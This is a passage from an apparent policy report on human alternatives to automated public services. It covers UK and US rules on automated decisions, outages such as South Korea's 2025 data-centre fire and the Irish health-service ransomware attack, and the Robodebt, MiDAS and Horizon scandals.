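### Britain moves the safeguard to after the decision

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now let software make significant decisions alone in most circumstances, but they must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The old restrictions still apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records or ethnic origin.

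A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in making it. In judging this, organisations must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement, which could clarify the law or weaken it without a new Act.

Supporters can reasonably argue that involving staff only when someone is unhappy with an automated decision suits most claims. When HMRC's software approves a straightforward child benefit claim in a few days, few parents would want to wait for a clerk. But like an appeal, this safeguard begins after the decision, when a wrongly refused claimant may already have missed a payment.

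The families in HMRC's travel-data case would first have had to show that the manual step by its staff was not meaningful involvement before they could use the Act. The SCHUFA ruling might have strengthened their argument, but British courts do not have to follow it because it came after the UK left the EU.

The 2025 Act also gives no one a right to apply at a counter or on a paper form. Under the Equality Act 2010, public bodies must make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, which can include another way to apply. Cost is one factor in deciding what is reasonable. Someone who is not disabled and dislikes the website generally has to rely on each department's policy.

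### The American opt-out that lasted a year

The White House's non-binding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* proposed in 2022 that people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human alternative, where appropriate. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies are run, made part of this proposal mandatory for agencies through memorandum M-24-10. Agencies had until December 2024 to give people a prominent and convenient way to choose a person over AI that affects their rights, including systems that help decide who receives benefits.

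The instruction had wide exceptions. It applied only "where practicable", so an agency could cite cost or staffing as a reason not to comply. It did not cover AI used solely to detect fraud, the kind of check that led to HMRC's suspensions. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive the requirement if it would seriously obstruct critical operations or increase overall risks to safety or rights.

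The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21, which contains no opt-out. For "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects, agencies must test the system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and keep suitable human oversight. People harmed by a decision should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using any system that doesn't meet the requirements, although waivers are possible. A companion memorandum on buying AI tells agencies to guard against lock-in, for example by securing the right to move their data, so federal policy now does more to help agencies leave a vendor than to help claimants opt out of an automated system.

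Both memoranda were orders from the president's staff to the agencies. A new administration can withdraw such orders, and they ordinarily give a claimant no grounds to sue. The Constitution offers firmer protection. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required New York to give welfare recipients a hearing with an impartial decision-maker before ending their payments, because recipients could go hungry while waiting for an appeal. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court told courts to weigh the person's interest and the risk of error against the government's interest, including the expense of a hearing. It held that the government could stop disability benefits before holding a hearing.

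Neither case concerned AI, and neither lets anyone refuse an automated system at the start. But both would help a family in the position of HMRC's claimants more than the lost opt-out would, because a hearing before the cut would let the family show that they had never left the country.

### Who can claim what, and at whose expense

| Rule | Layer it reaches | Who can use it | Whether cost can defeat it |
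|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels digital law | Contact channel | Anyone outside professional dealings | No, but the authority can choose an equivalent offline route |
| Substitute for the French permit portal | Contact channel, for submitting an application | People still blocked after asking for help | No stated exception |
| EU wallet rule | Identity check | Anyone who does without the wallet | No |
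| India's Aadhaar Act, section 7 | Identity check | Benefit claimants to whom the state has not assigned a number | No stated exception |
| GDPR Article 22 | Decision rule | Anyone facing a significant decision by software alone | Not directly, but a legislature can authorise automation to save money |
| UK Act of 2025 | Decision rule, after the decision | Much the same group | No general exception |
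| US memorandum M-25-21 | Decision rule, after the decision | People harmed by high-impact AI | Possibly, through "when appropriate" or a waiver |

None of these rules lets a claimant receive the benefit while keeping her record out of the system, and few legislatures would want to allow this, given the risk of fraud.

A strong right for everyone costs more than a narrow one, because the agency has to staff an alternative for people who could have managed without it. Under the French approach, the money goes to people the portal has blocked. If the help is good, it may serve them better than a counter crowded with people who merely prefer it. But they have to prove the failure to the administration that caused it, whereas Brussels requires no proof. Denmark falls between the two, with a compulsory mailbox and exemptions for people who cannot use it.

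### Whether anyone is at the counter

People who win a court order against the administration can wait a long time for it to be carried out. France's administrative courts received 5,678 requests to enforce their judgments in 2025, up 7.8% in a year, and the increase came mainly from cases about foreigners, according to Algérie360's *Jugements non exécutés par les préfectures*, which draws on the Conseil d'État's annual report. The courts had to open formal enforcement proceedings in 1,452 cases, or 2.2% of the decisions that went against the administration. That rate covers all kinds of dispute and suggests that agencies usually comply in the end. But in December 2025 a father in Marseille won an order for a permit within a month, and the prefecture did not issue it. His temporary permit ran out, and his employer stopped his wages.

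Going to court can become the way to reach an official. In Hauts-de-Seine, west of Paris, judges ordered the prefect to act in 407 of 1,291 urgent rulings on permit renewals between May 2025 and May 2026, according to a lawyers' association that is suing the prefect. The prefecture disputes the count. AFP's *Dans les Hauts-de-Seine, mobilisation contre le "cauchemar" du renouvellement des titres* (2026) also describes a Chinese graduate whose card expired in January 2025. He received a document proving his right to stay only on 30 September 2026, after a court order. The prefecture says that its backlog has fallen sharply and that 30 more staff joined the foreigners' service in 2026.

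The statutes leave staffing largely to the agencies. Before Brussels passed its law, the legal advisers asked the legislature to specify the cost of the service and minimum standards for quality, opening hours and distance. The final text provides for "adequate" access and opening hours suited to the public. Someone would have to go to court to establish whether an office open two mornings a week meets that standard.

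National totals can also hide an overloaded office. The French contact centre had 162 advisers and received 980,000 calls and 2.8 million emails in 2024. That is around 23,000 contacts per adviser, or roughly 100 every working day. Many were probably repeat attempts by the same people, and the ministry's figures in the judgment don't include how many the centre answered.

The judges in the 2026 case had a list of digital help points, which seemed to cover the country adequately, and the number of visitors for residence permits in 2024, which was 130,148. Neither shows how many people tried to book an appointment and failed. To count them, an inspector would have to try to book at each office as an applicant would and record how long the office took to offer a time.

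## Case reports of outages and destroyed infrastructure

A right to be served in person is of little use if staff cannot open the records. On 26 September 2025 a fire at South Korea's state data centre in Daejeon stopped 709 government systems, including those that staff use in local community centres, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire*. Someone who went to an office instead of using the government's websites could therefore face the same outage. Officials and auditors have since published enough about the fire to trace it from a single battery to the services that people lost.

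### A safety measure that started a fire

The National Information Resources Service, which runs the government's data centres, kept backup lithium-ion batteries in the same rooms as its servers. Financial News' *BAI* (2026) reports that the service had recognised the fire risk and was moving the batteries to the basement. During the move, a spark from one battery started a fire that burnt out machine room 7-1 on the fifth floor, according to 국가인공지능전략위원회's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a review by the national committee on AI strategy.

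The Board of Audit and Inspection, the state auditor, published its findings in September 2026. The main contractor had hired another company, which passed the work to two firms that lacked the registration required for electrical work. Their workers switched off only one of the eight battery racks and did not insulate the cable ends properly. The auditors presume this caused the fire, according to Segye Ilbo's *“보안구역이라 조사 거부”… 국정자원 화재는 ‘인재(人災)’였다* (2026). The data centre knew that outside workers were coming but did not check their qualifications.

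The fire service tried to inspect the building in April 2024, about 17 months before the fire, but a manager at the data centre told staff to refuse because the machine rooms were a security zone. (The Korea Times puts this five months before the fire, but the Korean reports date it to the spring of 2024.) An inspection might have led the centre to move the batteries sooner or to practise what to do if one caught fire, though it could not have found mistakes that workers made the following year.

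That practice would have helped, because staff did not follow the centre's manual, which told them to cut the power to the machine room and put waterproof covers over the equipment. They asked the firefighters to hold back water because it might damage the network. The worry was reasonable, but the firefighters did not begin spraying until three hours after the fire started, and by then the batteries were overheating out of control.

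### 96 systems destroyed, 709 stopped

The fire destroyed 96 systems. Staff switched off most of the others because the building had lost its cooling and the servers could have overheated. Because the fire had also disabled the inventory software, the Interior Ministry first counted 647 stopped systems and corrected the figure to 709 about two weeks later.

The NIRS fire disrupted postal deliveries, the main government portal and mobile identity cards days before Chuseok, the autumn holiday. Bereaved families had trouble booking a crematorium, and companies could not use the state's procurement system, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*.

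How quickly a system was restored depended partly on what backup it had elsewhere. The best protection is a second server that takes over at once. Copying only the data is cheaper, but engineers then still need machines to run the system on. Of the 647 systems first counted, 28 had a second server and 19 had copied data, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025). None of the 96 systems in the burnt room had a second server.

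According to Herald Business's *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공”* (2026), auditors working from the full list of systems counted 54 with some form of disaster recovery, only seven of which helped in the actual recovery. Another 237 systems, a third of the total, had backups, but kept them in the same machine room as the originals.

On 2 October, six days after the fire, 110 systems were running again, according to Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*. Engineers had restored 693 by 14 November and finished rebuilding the rest at another state centre, in Daegu, on 30 December. Most accounts say the outage lasted 95 days, which counts the time until the last systems returned. The last three supported officials' remote and mobile working, so the public would hardly have noticed their absence. Much of the harm to the public probably occurred in the first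 few weeks.

### The shared drive

The data on one system, the G-Drive, could not be restored. Civil servants kept working documents on this internal cloud store, and the fire destroyed all 858 terabytes of it. One Asia Business Daily report gives 125,000 actual users, while another says about 191,000 officials in 74 agencies lost files. The larger figure may include everyone with an account.

The G-Drive had no outside copy because the centre had considered it too large and unstructured to back up. Losses were smallest at the ministries that used it least. The Ministry of Personnel Management, which reportedly kept all its work there instead of on office computers, was badly affected. Officials elsewhere who still had copies on their own machines could carry on working. Nobody had planned those copies as a fallback, and a security manager might well have asked the officials to delete them.

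The Interior Ministry believes that final reports survive, because officials also store documents for approval in a separate system. That would preserve a record of what the government decided, but drafts, notes and calculations may be gone. Someone who contests a decision sometimes needs those to show how an official reached it.

### How disease reporting carried on

One of the stopped systems collects infectious disease reports from the whole country. Doctors and laboratories normally send them electronically, and the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency sees the figures almost at once. A backup in several regions was still being developed and not yet fully working. The system was down for just over a month, until 28 October.

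The agency replaced it with three reporting routes. For the most dangerous diseases, such as Middle East respiratory syndrome, doctors rang its existing hotline. For diseases they must report within 24 hours, such as measles, doctors telephoned or faxed the local health centre, where an official typed the main facts into an online form from Naver, a Korean internet company. For influenza and other diseases that only selected clinics monitor, staff uploaded spreadsheets through Google Forms. The agency had the online forms running within a day.

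After the system returned, the health centres uploaded the official notifications to it, and the agency compared the totals for 21 diseases.

| | Temporary forms | Restored system |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 diseases | 3,913 | 4,098 |
| Chickenpox | 1,663 | 1,772 |
| Hepatitis C | 350 | 401 |
| Measles | 34 | 35 |

The temporary forms recorded about 95% as many cases as the restored system, and some of the missing cases probably entered that system later, after laboratory confirmation. The correlation between the two sets of totals was 0.99, but this is weaker evidence that the forms were complete, because forms that missed half the cases of every disease would have produced a correlation of 1.

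The forms left out names, birth dates and identity numbers to protect patients, so officials could count cases but did not have the full record of each one. They also had to do part of the work twice. Nobody measured how quickly health officials responded to outbreaks during that month, so it is unclear whether the slower reporting made anyone ill.

This fallback had favourable conditions. Doctors were already legally required to report, the local health centres already had staff who dealt with them, and the agency needed only a few facts about each case. The forms also relied on two commercial companies whose servers were elsewhere. A telephone line alone could not have handled so many reports, and paper would have been slower.

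### What the fire cost

The auditors put the damage at 351.1 billion won, about $261 million, whereas the data centre had estimated 59.7 billion. The centre had counted only direct damage, which the auditors put at 101.7 billion, 70% more than the centre's figure. The other 249.4 billion is an estimate for the lost files, officials' lost working time and the public's inconvenience.

The indirect part of the estimate is less certain because it depends on the value assigned to an hour of a citizen's time. But leaving it out would value that time at zero and make protection look like poor value for money. For 2026, the National Assembly approved 343.4 billion won to improve disaster recovery and begin moving out of the Daejeon centre, nearly as much as the auditors' estimate for this one fire.

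### The reform of October 2026

On 2 October 2026 the Interior Ministry announced new rules for some 15,000 public information systems. The ministry used to grade them mainly by number of users and now grades them by their effect on people's lives. The change matters for systems such as cremation booking, which few people use in any given week but which bereaved families cannot put off using. Each grade has a recovery target, according to 김, reporting for the news agency Newspim.

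| Grade | Time allowed to restore the service | Practice in switching to the backup |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 hour | Every year |
| A2 | 3 to 12 hours | Every year |
| A3 | 1 to 5 days | At least once every three years |
| A4 | 3 weeks | None announced |

Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems* reports that each of the 76 top-grade systems will have a second system in another data centre. Thirteen urgent ones, including resident registration and an ambulance system, should have theirs by mid-2027. The ministry plans to do the same for the other important systems in Daejeon by 2028 and for those in its Gwangju and Daegu centres by 2030, when it will also close the Daejeon centre.

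Until then, the one-hour target is a promise for most of the systems it covers. But the practice runs are an improvement, given that only seven of the 54 recovery systems were any use in 2025. They also test whether staff respond, and a second data centre cannot guarantee that they will. Asia Business Daily's *Went on Vacation Despite Knowing of Network Outage* reports that when a government network failed in 2023, a warning appeared at 1:40 a.m. and went unseen for nearly seven hours because the alert window was off.

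The reform adds redundancy in hosting and records. Neither newspaper reports any measure that adds a counter, telephone line or paper procedure. Each agency must write a three-year plan for dealing with failures and could choose to include manual work in it.

The ministry's priorities are defensible. South Korea already has community centres with counters, and more of them would not have helped while their records were unavailable. If a service does return within an hour, hardly anyone needs a paper form. But a second site protects best against disasters confined to one place. An attacker who gets into the network can reach both sites, and a copy that updates in real time will also copy any damage to the data.

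### Cyberattacks on Irish hospitals and Ukrainian registers

In Ireland, criminals disabled much of the network of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the public health system. The consultancy PwC reconstructed the attack in a review that the HSE published in December 2021. On 18 March an employee opened a spreadsheet attached to a fraudulent email. The attackers used it to get in and spent eight weeks moving through the network. Security software detected suspicious activity several times, but the HSE did not investigate properly. On 14 May the attackers encrypted files across the network and demanded money to unlock them, and the HSE switched off all its systems to stop the attack from spreading.

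Doctors and nurses went back to pen and paper. They could still examine patients, but they had lost easy access to earlier scans, test results and appointment lists. Hospitals continued emergency care but cancelled many outpatient appointments. COVID-19 vaccinations also continued, with the help of a separate cloud system the attackers had not reached.

Six days after the attack, the criminals released the key, and the Irish government said it had paid nothing. Even with the key, the HSE needed until 21 September, more than four months, to unlock all its servers and restore nearly all its applications. The attackers' release of the key was still Ireland's most effective fallback for recovering the records. PwC thought that recovery would probably have taken considerably longer without it. The HSE might also have lost data for good, because it had copied its backups to offline tape only periodically.

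Ukraine's Justice Ministry suspended its state registers after a cyberattack on 19 December 2024, which officials attributed to Russia. The registers record births, deaths, marriages, companies and property, and many other services query them. Some services in Diia, the government app, therefore stopped too, although nobody had attacked the app itself.

Registry offices kept recording births, deaths and marriages on paper, for staff to enter in the registers later. Property sales were harder to continue, because a notary must check who owns a flat before transferring it. The ministry restored the registers in stages, finishing about a month after the attack. A pro-Russian group claimed to have deleted the backups too. The recovery suggests that usable copies survived, but most of what outsiders know comes from the ministry, which has good reason to withhold details during a war. This makes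 the evidence much weaker than PwC's review of the Irish attack.

### Two days without the Czech citizen portal

A much milder attack hit the Czech Republic on Sunday 29 November 2026. Intruders entered the software used to edit the Citizen Portal, where people request official extracts and submit applications, and changed the website's heading to announce the hack. Slížek reported in *Portál občana i eDoklady jsou opět dostupné, kvůli útoku nefungovaly dva dny* that the state's Digital and Information Agency had switched off the portal as a precaution, along with a public information site and eDoklady, an app that lets people show an identity card on their phones.

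The Czech state agency DIA began shutting down online services, including the citizen portal and the eDoklady identity app, at about 10:50 on a Sunday morning, according to Lupa.cz's *Někdo se pokusil o kyberútok na Portál občana, hlásí státní agentura DIA*. It announced their return about 46 hours later, shortly after nine on Tuesday morning, according to ČT24's *Portály občana a veřejné správy a eDoklady postupně obnovují provoz*. The portal has some 2.7 million users and the app 1.1 million.

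The personal finance site Měšec.cz (2026) advised anyone who needed to prove their identity to carry their physical card. The agency's spokesman told iDNES.cz (*Hackeři vyřadili Portál občana*) that police could identify people by other means, and that people who needed an extract could go to an office or to Czech POINT, a network of public service counters. The state's electronic mailboxes still worked through their own website. Citizen Identity, the portal's login, also still worked because it was a separate system.

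The alternatives worked because the fault affected only the contact channel and the identity app. Counter staff could still access the records, unlike in South Korea. People also still had their plastic cards, because the phone version is optional. If a country keeps a physical card for people who decline the app, everyone can use it when the app fails.

It remains uncertain whether personal data leaked, because the assurance that none did comes from the agency itself. Nobody has published how many people went to a counter instead or missed a deadline. To preserve evidence, the agency put no notice on the closed sites, so users had to learn about the alternatives from the news. Its head later said that nobody had updated the editing software since 2023 and that someone had made a mistake in managing access, according to iDNES.cz's *Hackerský útok na Portál občana?*.

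### The American outages of November 2026

At about 3:30 p.m. on Friday 13 November 2026, the network that links American air traffic controllers became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that guide planes between airports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) held nearly all departing flights until 8:15 p.m., according to Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. The hold lasted less than five hours but disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*.

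Grounding planes is a crude fallback, but it is safe and needs no data. Most public services have no equivalent. For example, a benefits agency that stops everything while it looks for a fault leaves people without money.

Investigators agree that the trouble started at a radio site in Arkansas, where an employee of L3Harris, the contractor that has run the network since 2002, installed equipment. The FAA's head told Congress that the employee was connecting it to a faulty fibre line. The equipment then sent connection attempts so fast that it overloaded routers elsewhere.

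The companies dispute who was responsible. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Cisco, which made one type, and the transportation secretary both say the two can work together if properly integrated. HPE, whose subsidiary made the new equipment, says the equipment worked as the contractor had configured it. Cisco also thinks L3Harris prolonged the failure by detecting it late, and an inspector general is investigating, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. None of the companies disputes that one installation at a remote site could disrupt most of a national network.

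Other failures came within days. Microsoft's email and office services were down for about 36 hours for many users, including governments. A network at the National Security Agency (NSA) was degraded during maintenance, and Apple, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase also had trouble. Workday, a personnel software supplier, shut its customers out after its backup site connected to live databases during a failed test, according to Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages*. South Korea's yearly practice runs carry the same risk, which is a reason to hold them at quiet times and plan how to stop one halfway. They are still worth holding, because an untested backup may fail in the same way during a real emergency.

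The Straits Times' *‘Malicious’ activity not behind US tech outages, say security officials* reports that officials told Congress the outages were separate and that they had no sign of an attack. Separate outages can still share a cause. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that organisations now have to update their systems more often, and he linked the NSA's trouble to an update for a flaw that someone had found with the help of AI. If software finds flaws faster, agencies must change working systems more often, and each change could break something.

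So far, this is only a plausible explanation for some of the outages. One newspaper reported that a wave of such repairs had overwhelmed the NSA's and Wall Street's systems, but Reuters could not confirm it, according to Khaleej Times' *Tech outage wave reaches US government; Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026). Others suspected recent staff cuts, but there is no evidence that these caused the outages either. The failure that grounded the planes seems to have started with new equipment, which fits neither theory especially well.

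### Why some failures did lasting harm

The length of an outage is a poor guide to its harm. Korean officials lost their disease reporting system for a month and still counted most cases, while a family that could not book a cremation had an urgent problem on the first day.

The effect of an outage seems to have depended largely on whether people needed to give the state new information or look up something it already held. A registrar can write down a birth and a doctor can fax a measles case without seeing any old record. But a notary needs existing records to complete the sale of a flat, and a surgeon may need last month's scan. Paper is a good fallback for the first kind of task. The second requires a readable copy kept outside the failed system, such as a plastic identity card that its holder carries or even just last night's list on a disconnected computer.

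Separation between layers helped keep services running. The Czech login kept working because it did not depend on the portal, and the Irish vaccination system because it was outside the HSE's network. In Daejeon, having hundreds of systems with different purposes and owners gave no protection because they shared a building, and a fire in one room stopped them all. eGovPH, the Philippine app, had the same problem on a smaller scale when users of one new feature slowed it down for everyone else.

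In these accounts, people were helped by fallbacks open to everybody, often a counter, a card or a hotline that the state already maintained for another reason. None of the accounts describes anyone who was protected because they had individually opted out. This is still an indirect argument for opt-out rights, since they give agencies a reason to keep such fallbacks working all year. The argument holds only if the alternative can access the records or work without them, and can serve more people than usual.

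### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

Auditors investigated the Daejeon data centre because it had burnt, and few newspapers cover an outage that staff fix quickly. A reader who relied only on published cases would therefore overestimate how often central systems fail. The cases also cannot show whether separate systems would have done better, because the national news may never report that a small agency lost its server for a week.

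The causes identified in case reports should also be treated with some caution. After a disaster, investigators look for broken rules and usually find some. Other data centres may also have careless subcontractors, untested backups and unread manuals without ever having a fire. To learn how dangerous these faults are, researchers would have to look for them at sites that have not had a disaster.

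After the fire, South Korea's government surveyed all 1,459 facilities that house public information systems and found 56, or about 4%, where the lithium batteries were not properly separated from other equipment. This shows how common one hazard is, but not how often fires occur. If the ministry also published how many of its 76 most important systems switched to their backups within the hour during the yearly practice runs, people could judge the new arrangement without waiting for another fire.

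## Case reports of automated decisions that people could not escape

Wrong automated decisions are harder to notice than an outage, which affects everyone at once, because each person sees only her own letter and may think the mistake is hers. Three systems made wrong decisions on a large scale: Australia's Robodebt scheme, which claimed back welfare payments; Michigan's MiDAS, which looked for unemployment fraud; and Horizon, the accounting software in Britain's post offices. None offered an opt-out, so the argument for one has to rest on indirect evidence, such as what happened when staff handled a case themselves.

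### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australians on income support report their earnings every two weeks, and the government uses each report to calculate their payment, as the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* explains. The Robodebt scheme compared these reports with the yearly totals that employers gave the tax office. It ran under several names from a pilot in early 2015 until late 2019, according to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a page of staff instructions from the benefit agency, Services Australia.

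The Royal Commission into the scheme set out the steps in its 2023 report, excerpted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments over three tax years. Where the two sets of figures differed, the recipient had to go online and explain why. If she did not reply, could not explain the difference or accepted the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights under review. Any fortnight in which the average was too high for the benefit she had received counted as an overpayment.

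Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December and then loses her job. From January to June she earns nothing and lawfully claims A$550 a fortnight. The Australian tax year starts in July, so her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. To keep the sums simple, assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight.

| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
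|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight, July to December | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Income per fortnight, January to June | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight, January to June | A$550 | A$100 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The department could add a 10% penalty, which would bring her debt to A$6,435, although she had reported every fortnight correctly.

The result depends on the employment dates the employer gave, because the software often averaged income over that period. If hers had stated July to December, all the income would have fallen in months when she was not claiming, and she would have owed nothing. But some employers gave the wrong period, and correct dates did not help people whose hours changed from week to week. Students were also at risk because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide, as the Commission's expert noted in *Why robodebt's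 use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined a recipient's file and used their legal powers to ask employers for details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove what they had earned in particular fortnights up to five years earlier, though nobody had warned them to keep their payslips. If they did nothing, the department could withhold part of their benefit or take their tax refund.

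She could appeal to a tribunal, and many people who appealed won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous first-tier decisions against averaging. But the tribunal did not publish those decisions, they did not bind the department in other cases, and the department did not bring an appeal that could have produced a public ruling. According to Bednarz and Zalnieriute (2023), in *Automated States*, tribunal members corrected only 0.05% of the debts.

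The government had early warnings. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised in 2014 that debts based on averaging would be inconsistent with the law. The proposal sent to ministers in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said that income would be assessed in the same way as before. The Commission concluded from the pilot's results that about 60% of the planned interventions would probably produce inaccurate debts. In January 2017 an employee told a journalist that colleagues had predicted inaccurate debts, and that officers could not check the software's results against evidence people had already supplied.

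The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated that year, and the Commission found that both departments involved had misled his office. According to Gizmodo Australia, he accepted in his report that the system could calculate a debt accurately if the person entered their employment income properly. Even if that was right, it did not help the people who had not entered it, whose income the software averaged.

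Two test cases in the Federal Court ended the scheme. In the first, the department reduced Madeleine Masterton's debt to zero after she sued, so the court had nothing left to decide. In the second, brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded, and in November 2019 the court declared her debt unlawful. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that month. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. Other counts are higher. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese referred to more than 500,000 victims in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, though that figure may include people who had not yet paid anything.

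A class action brought another A$112 million in 2020. After the Commission published evidence of what officials knew, the claimants reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay A$475 million more.

### MiDAS and silence as proof of fraud

Michigan laid off staff at its unemployment agency and introduced a $46 million automated system, which began making fraud findings in late 2013. The system treated any discrepancy in a person's data as evidence of illegal conduct, according to *Technology and Public Law*, a chapter on automation in government. Claimants alleged that it then sent them a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped checking because their benefits had ended, and found them guilty of fraud by default if they did not answer within ten days. They said it also spread earnings over the weeks of a quarter, much as Robodebt spread them over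 a longer period. These allegations appear in a 2019 federal appeals court opinion, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, which had to assume at that stage that they were true.

The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, so someone who supposedly owed $1,000 had to pay $5,000, plus interest. The state took people's tax refunds and part of their wages, and 1,100 of those wrongly accused filed for bankruptcy. People could protest within 30 days of the decision, but some first learned of it when their tax refund disappeared.

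MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud by mid-2015, and a state review of some of them found 93% to be wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The 93% came from the agency's own review, though *Technology and Public Law* attributes it to the state's auditor, and it applied to decisions the computer had made, according to the Associated Press (2017). The agency later reviewed a larger set and found errors in 85% of 40,195 decisions made by software alone and in 44% of 22,589 in which staff took some part, Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* (2018). Together that is about 44,000 wrong accusations.

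Partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency owed refunds in 13% of the reversed cases and had paid out $722,093, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In many of the other reversed cases, the agency had collected nothing on the penalty, but those people had still had a fraud finding and a large debt against their names.

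It is unclear who in the agency first knew of the fault. Claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in 2015, and the automatic findings ended that summer, less than two years after they began. In a 2017 settlement, the agency agreed not to use the automated functions without human review. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in a class action in 2022 that people could claim damages from state agencies for violating their constitutional rights, and the state settled the case for $20 million in January 2023. At the end of 2023, the agency was still planning to replace the technology, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023).

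### Horizon and the missing money

Horizon calculated how much a branch should have, but people at the state-owned Post Office decided to treat a shortfall as a debt or a crime. Most branches belong to postmasters, who run them under contract, so the system trapped the people behind the counter rather than the customers.

By early 2002 every Post Office branch used Horizon. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that bugs in the system sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. Some employees of Fujitsu, the supplier, knew before the launch that this could happen. Postmasters began complaining almost as soon as they had the system, and the inquiry is satisfied that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that it could be wrong. The Post Office kept claiming that the data was always accurate.

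A postmaster whose accounts showed a false shortfall could pay it, dispute it or resign. Those who returned after a suspension had usually accepted liability for the shortfall. In England and Wales the Post Office could also prosecute people itself, and it did so using Horizon data until autumn 2013. For most of that time, courts presumed that a computer had been working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence of bugs. Many defendants faced charges of both theft and false accounting. The inquiry's chair, a retired judge, has little doubt that lawyers advised many of them to admit false accounting, because a conviction for theft would probably have meant prison.

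He estimates that about 1,000 people across the United Kingdom were convicted on Horizon evidence. Lower figures of around 700 usually leave out cases brought by other prosecutors. Between 50 and 60 more people were prosecuted but not convicted. Thousands lost money or their contracts without going to court, and the families of 13 people who killed themselves attribute the deaths to Horizon. By the end of September 2026, over 14,000 claimants had received about £1.7 billion, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

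Postmasters formed an alliance in 2009, and about 555 of them took the Post Office to court. In 2019 the judge accepted their main arguments in two judgments, about twenty years after the first branches began using Horizon. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions by statute in 2024, after a television drama made the case famous. Branches still use a version of the software, and the inquiry doubts whether it is as robust as people had assumed.

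The account of who knew what is still incomplete. The inquiry has published only the volume on human impact and compensation, and Williams (2026) wrote in July, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, that the other five volumes were some months away. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that police are concentrating on 15 suspects.

### Who could have used an opt-out

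Many people in Michigan did not know that software was judging them, so a right to request a human decision would not have helped them. They needed a rule that applied without a request, such as a ban on treating a failure to respond as guilt. The EU's Court of Justice reads Article 22 of the GDPR as a rule that applies without a request. The Michigan settlement also worked this way, requiring human review of everyone's case.

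Others would have known about the right but been afraid to use it. A Robodebt recipient living on benefits depended on a department that could reduce her next payment. Postmasters risked losing the contracts that supported their shops and often their families, and many paid for losses that had never happened. People under that much pressure might well hesitate to reject the official system if doing so could make them look guilty. A law could forbid officials to infer guilt from that choice and require payments to continue in the meantime. It is uncertain whether people would trust such a law, because none of these inquiries could observe anyone making the choice.

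In many cases a human decision would have changed little, because the human would have applied the same faulty rule. Staff averaged incomes in Robodebt's pilot, called the "Manual Intervention Process", before the online version existed. Auditors, investigators, prosecutors and sometimes juries considered Horizon shortfalls, but they mostly had the same printouts.

In Michigan, the error rate was 44% in cases with staff involved. If the same rate had applied to the 40,195 people judged by software alone, roughly 18,000 of them would have been falsely accused, instead of about 34,000. That would have been a large improvement, but 18,000 false accusations would still have been a scandal. The estimate is uncertain because staff may have handled different kinds of cases, and having "some part" in a case could mean they did very little.

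Robodebt recipients would have gained more from a right to opt for the old investigation, in which an officer obtained the pay records, because it would have changed the evidence as well as the decision-maker. The woman in the example would have owed nothing once her employer confirmed when she had worked.

A right to manual review would have been hard to provide on a large scale. Staff had already reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies by hand for each of the tax years involved. At 20,000 files a year, reviewing all 866,857 would have taken 43 years. Even if only one recipient in ten had insisted on manual review, the work would have taken more than four years. The government would have had to hire investigators, shrink the scheme or restrict the right. Since the scheme was meant to save money, ministers would probably have tried to restrict the right first.

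### Lawsuits or a second set of books

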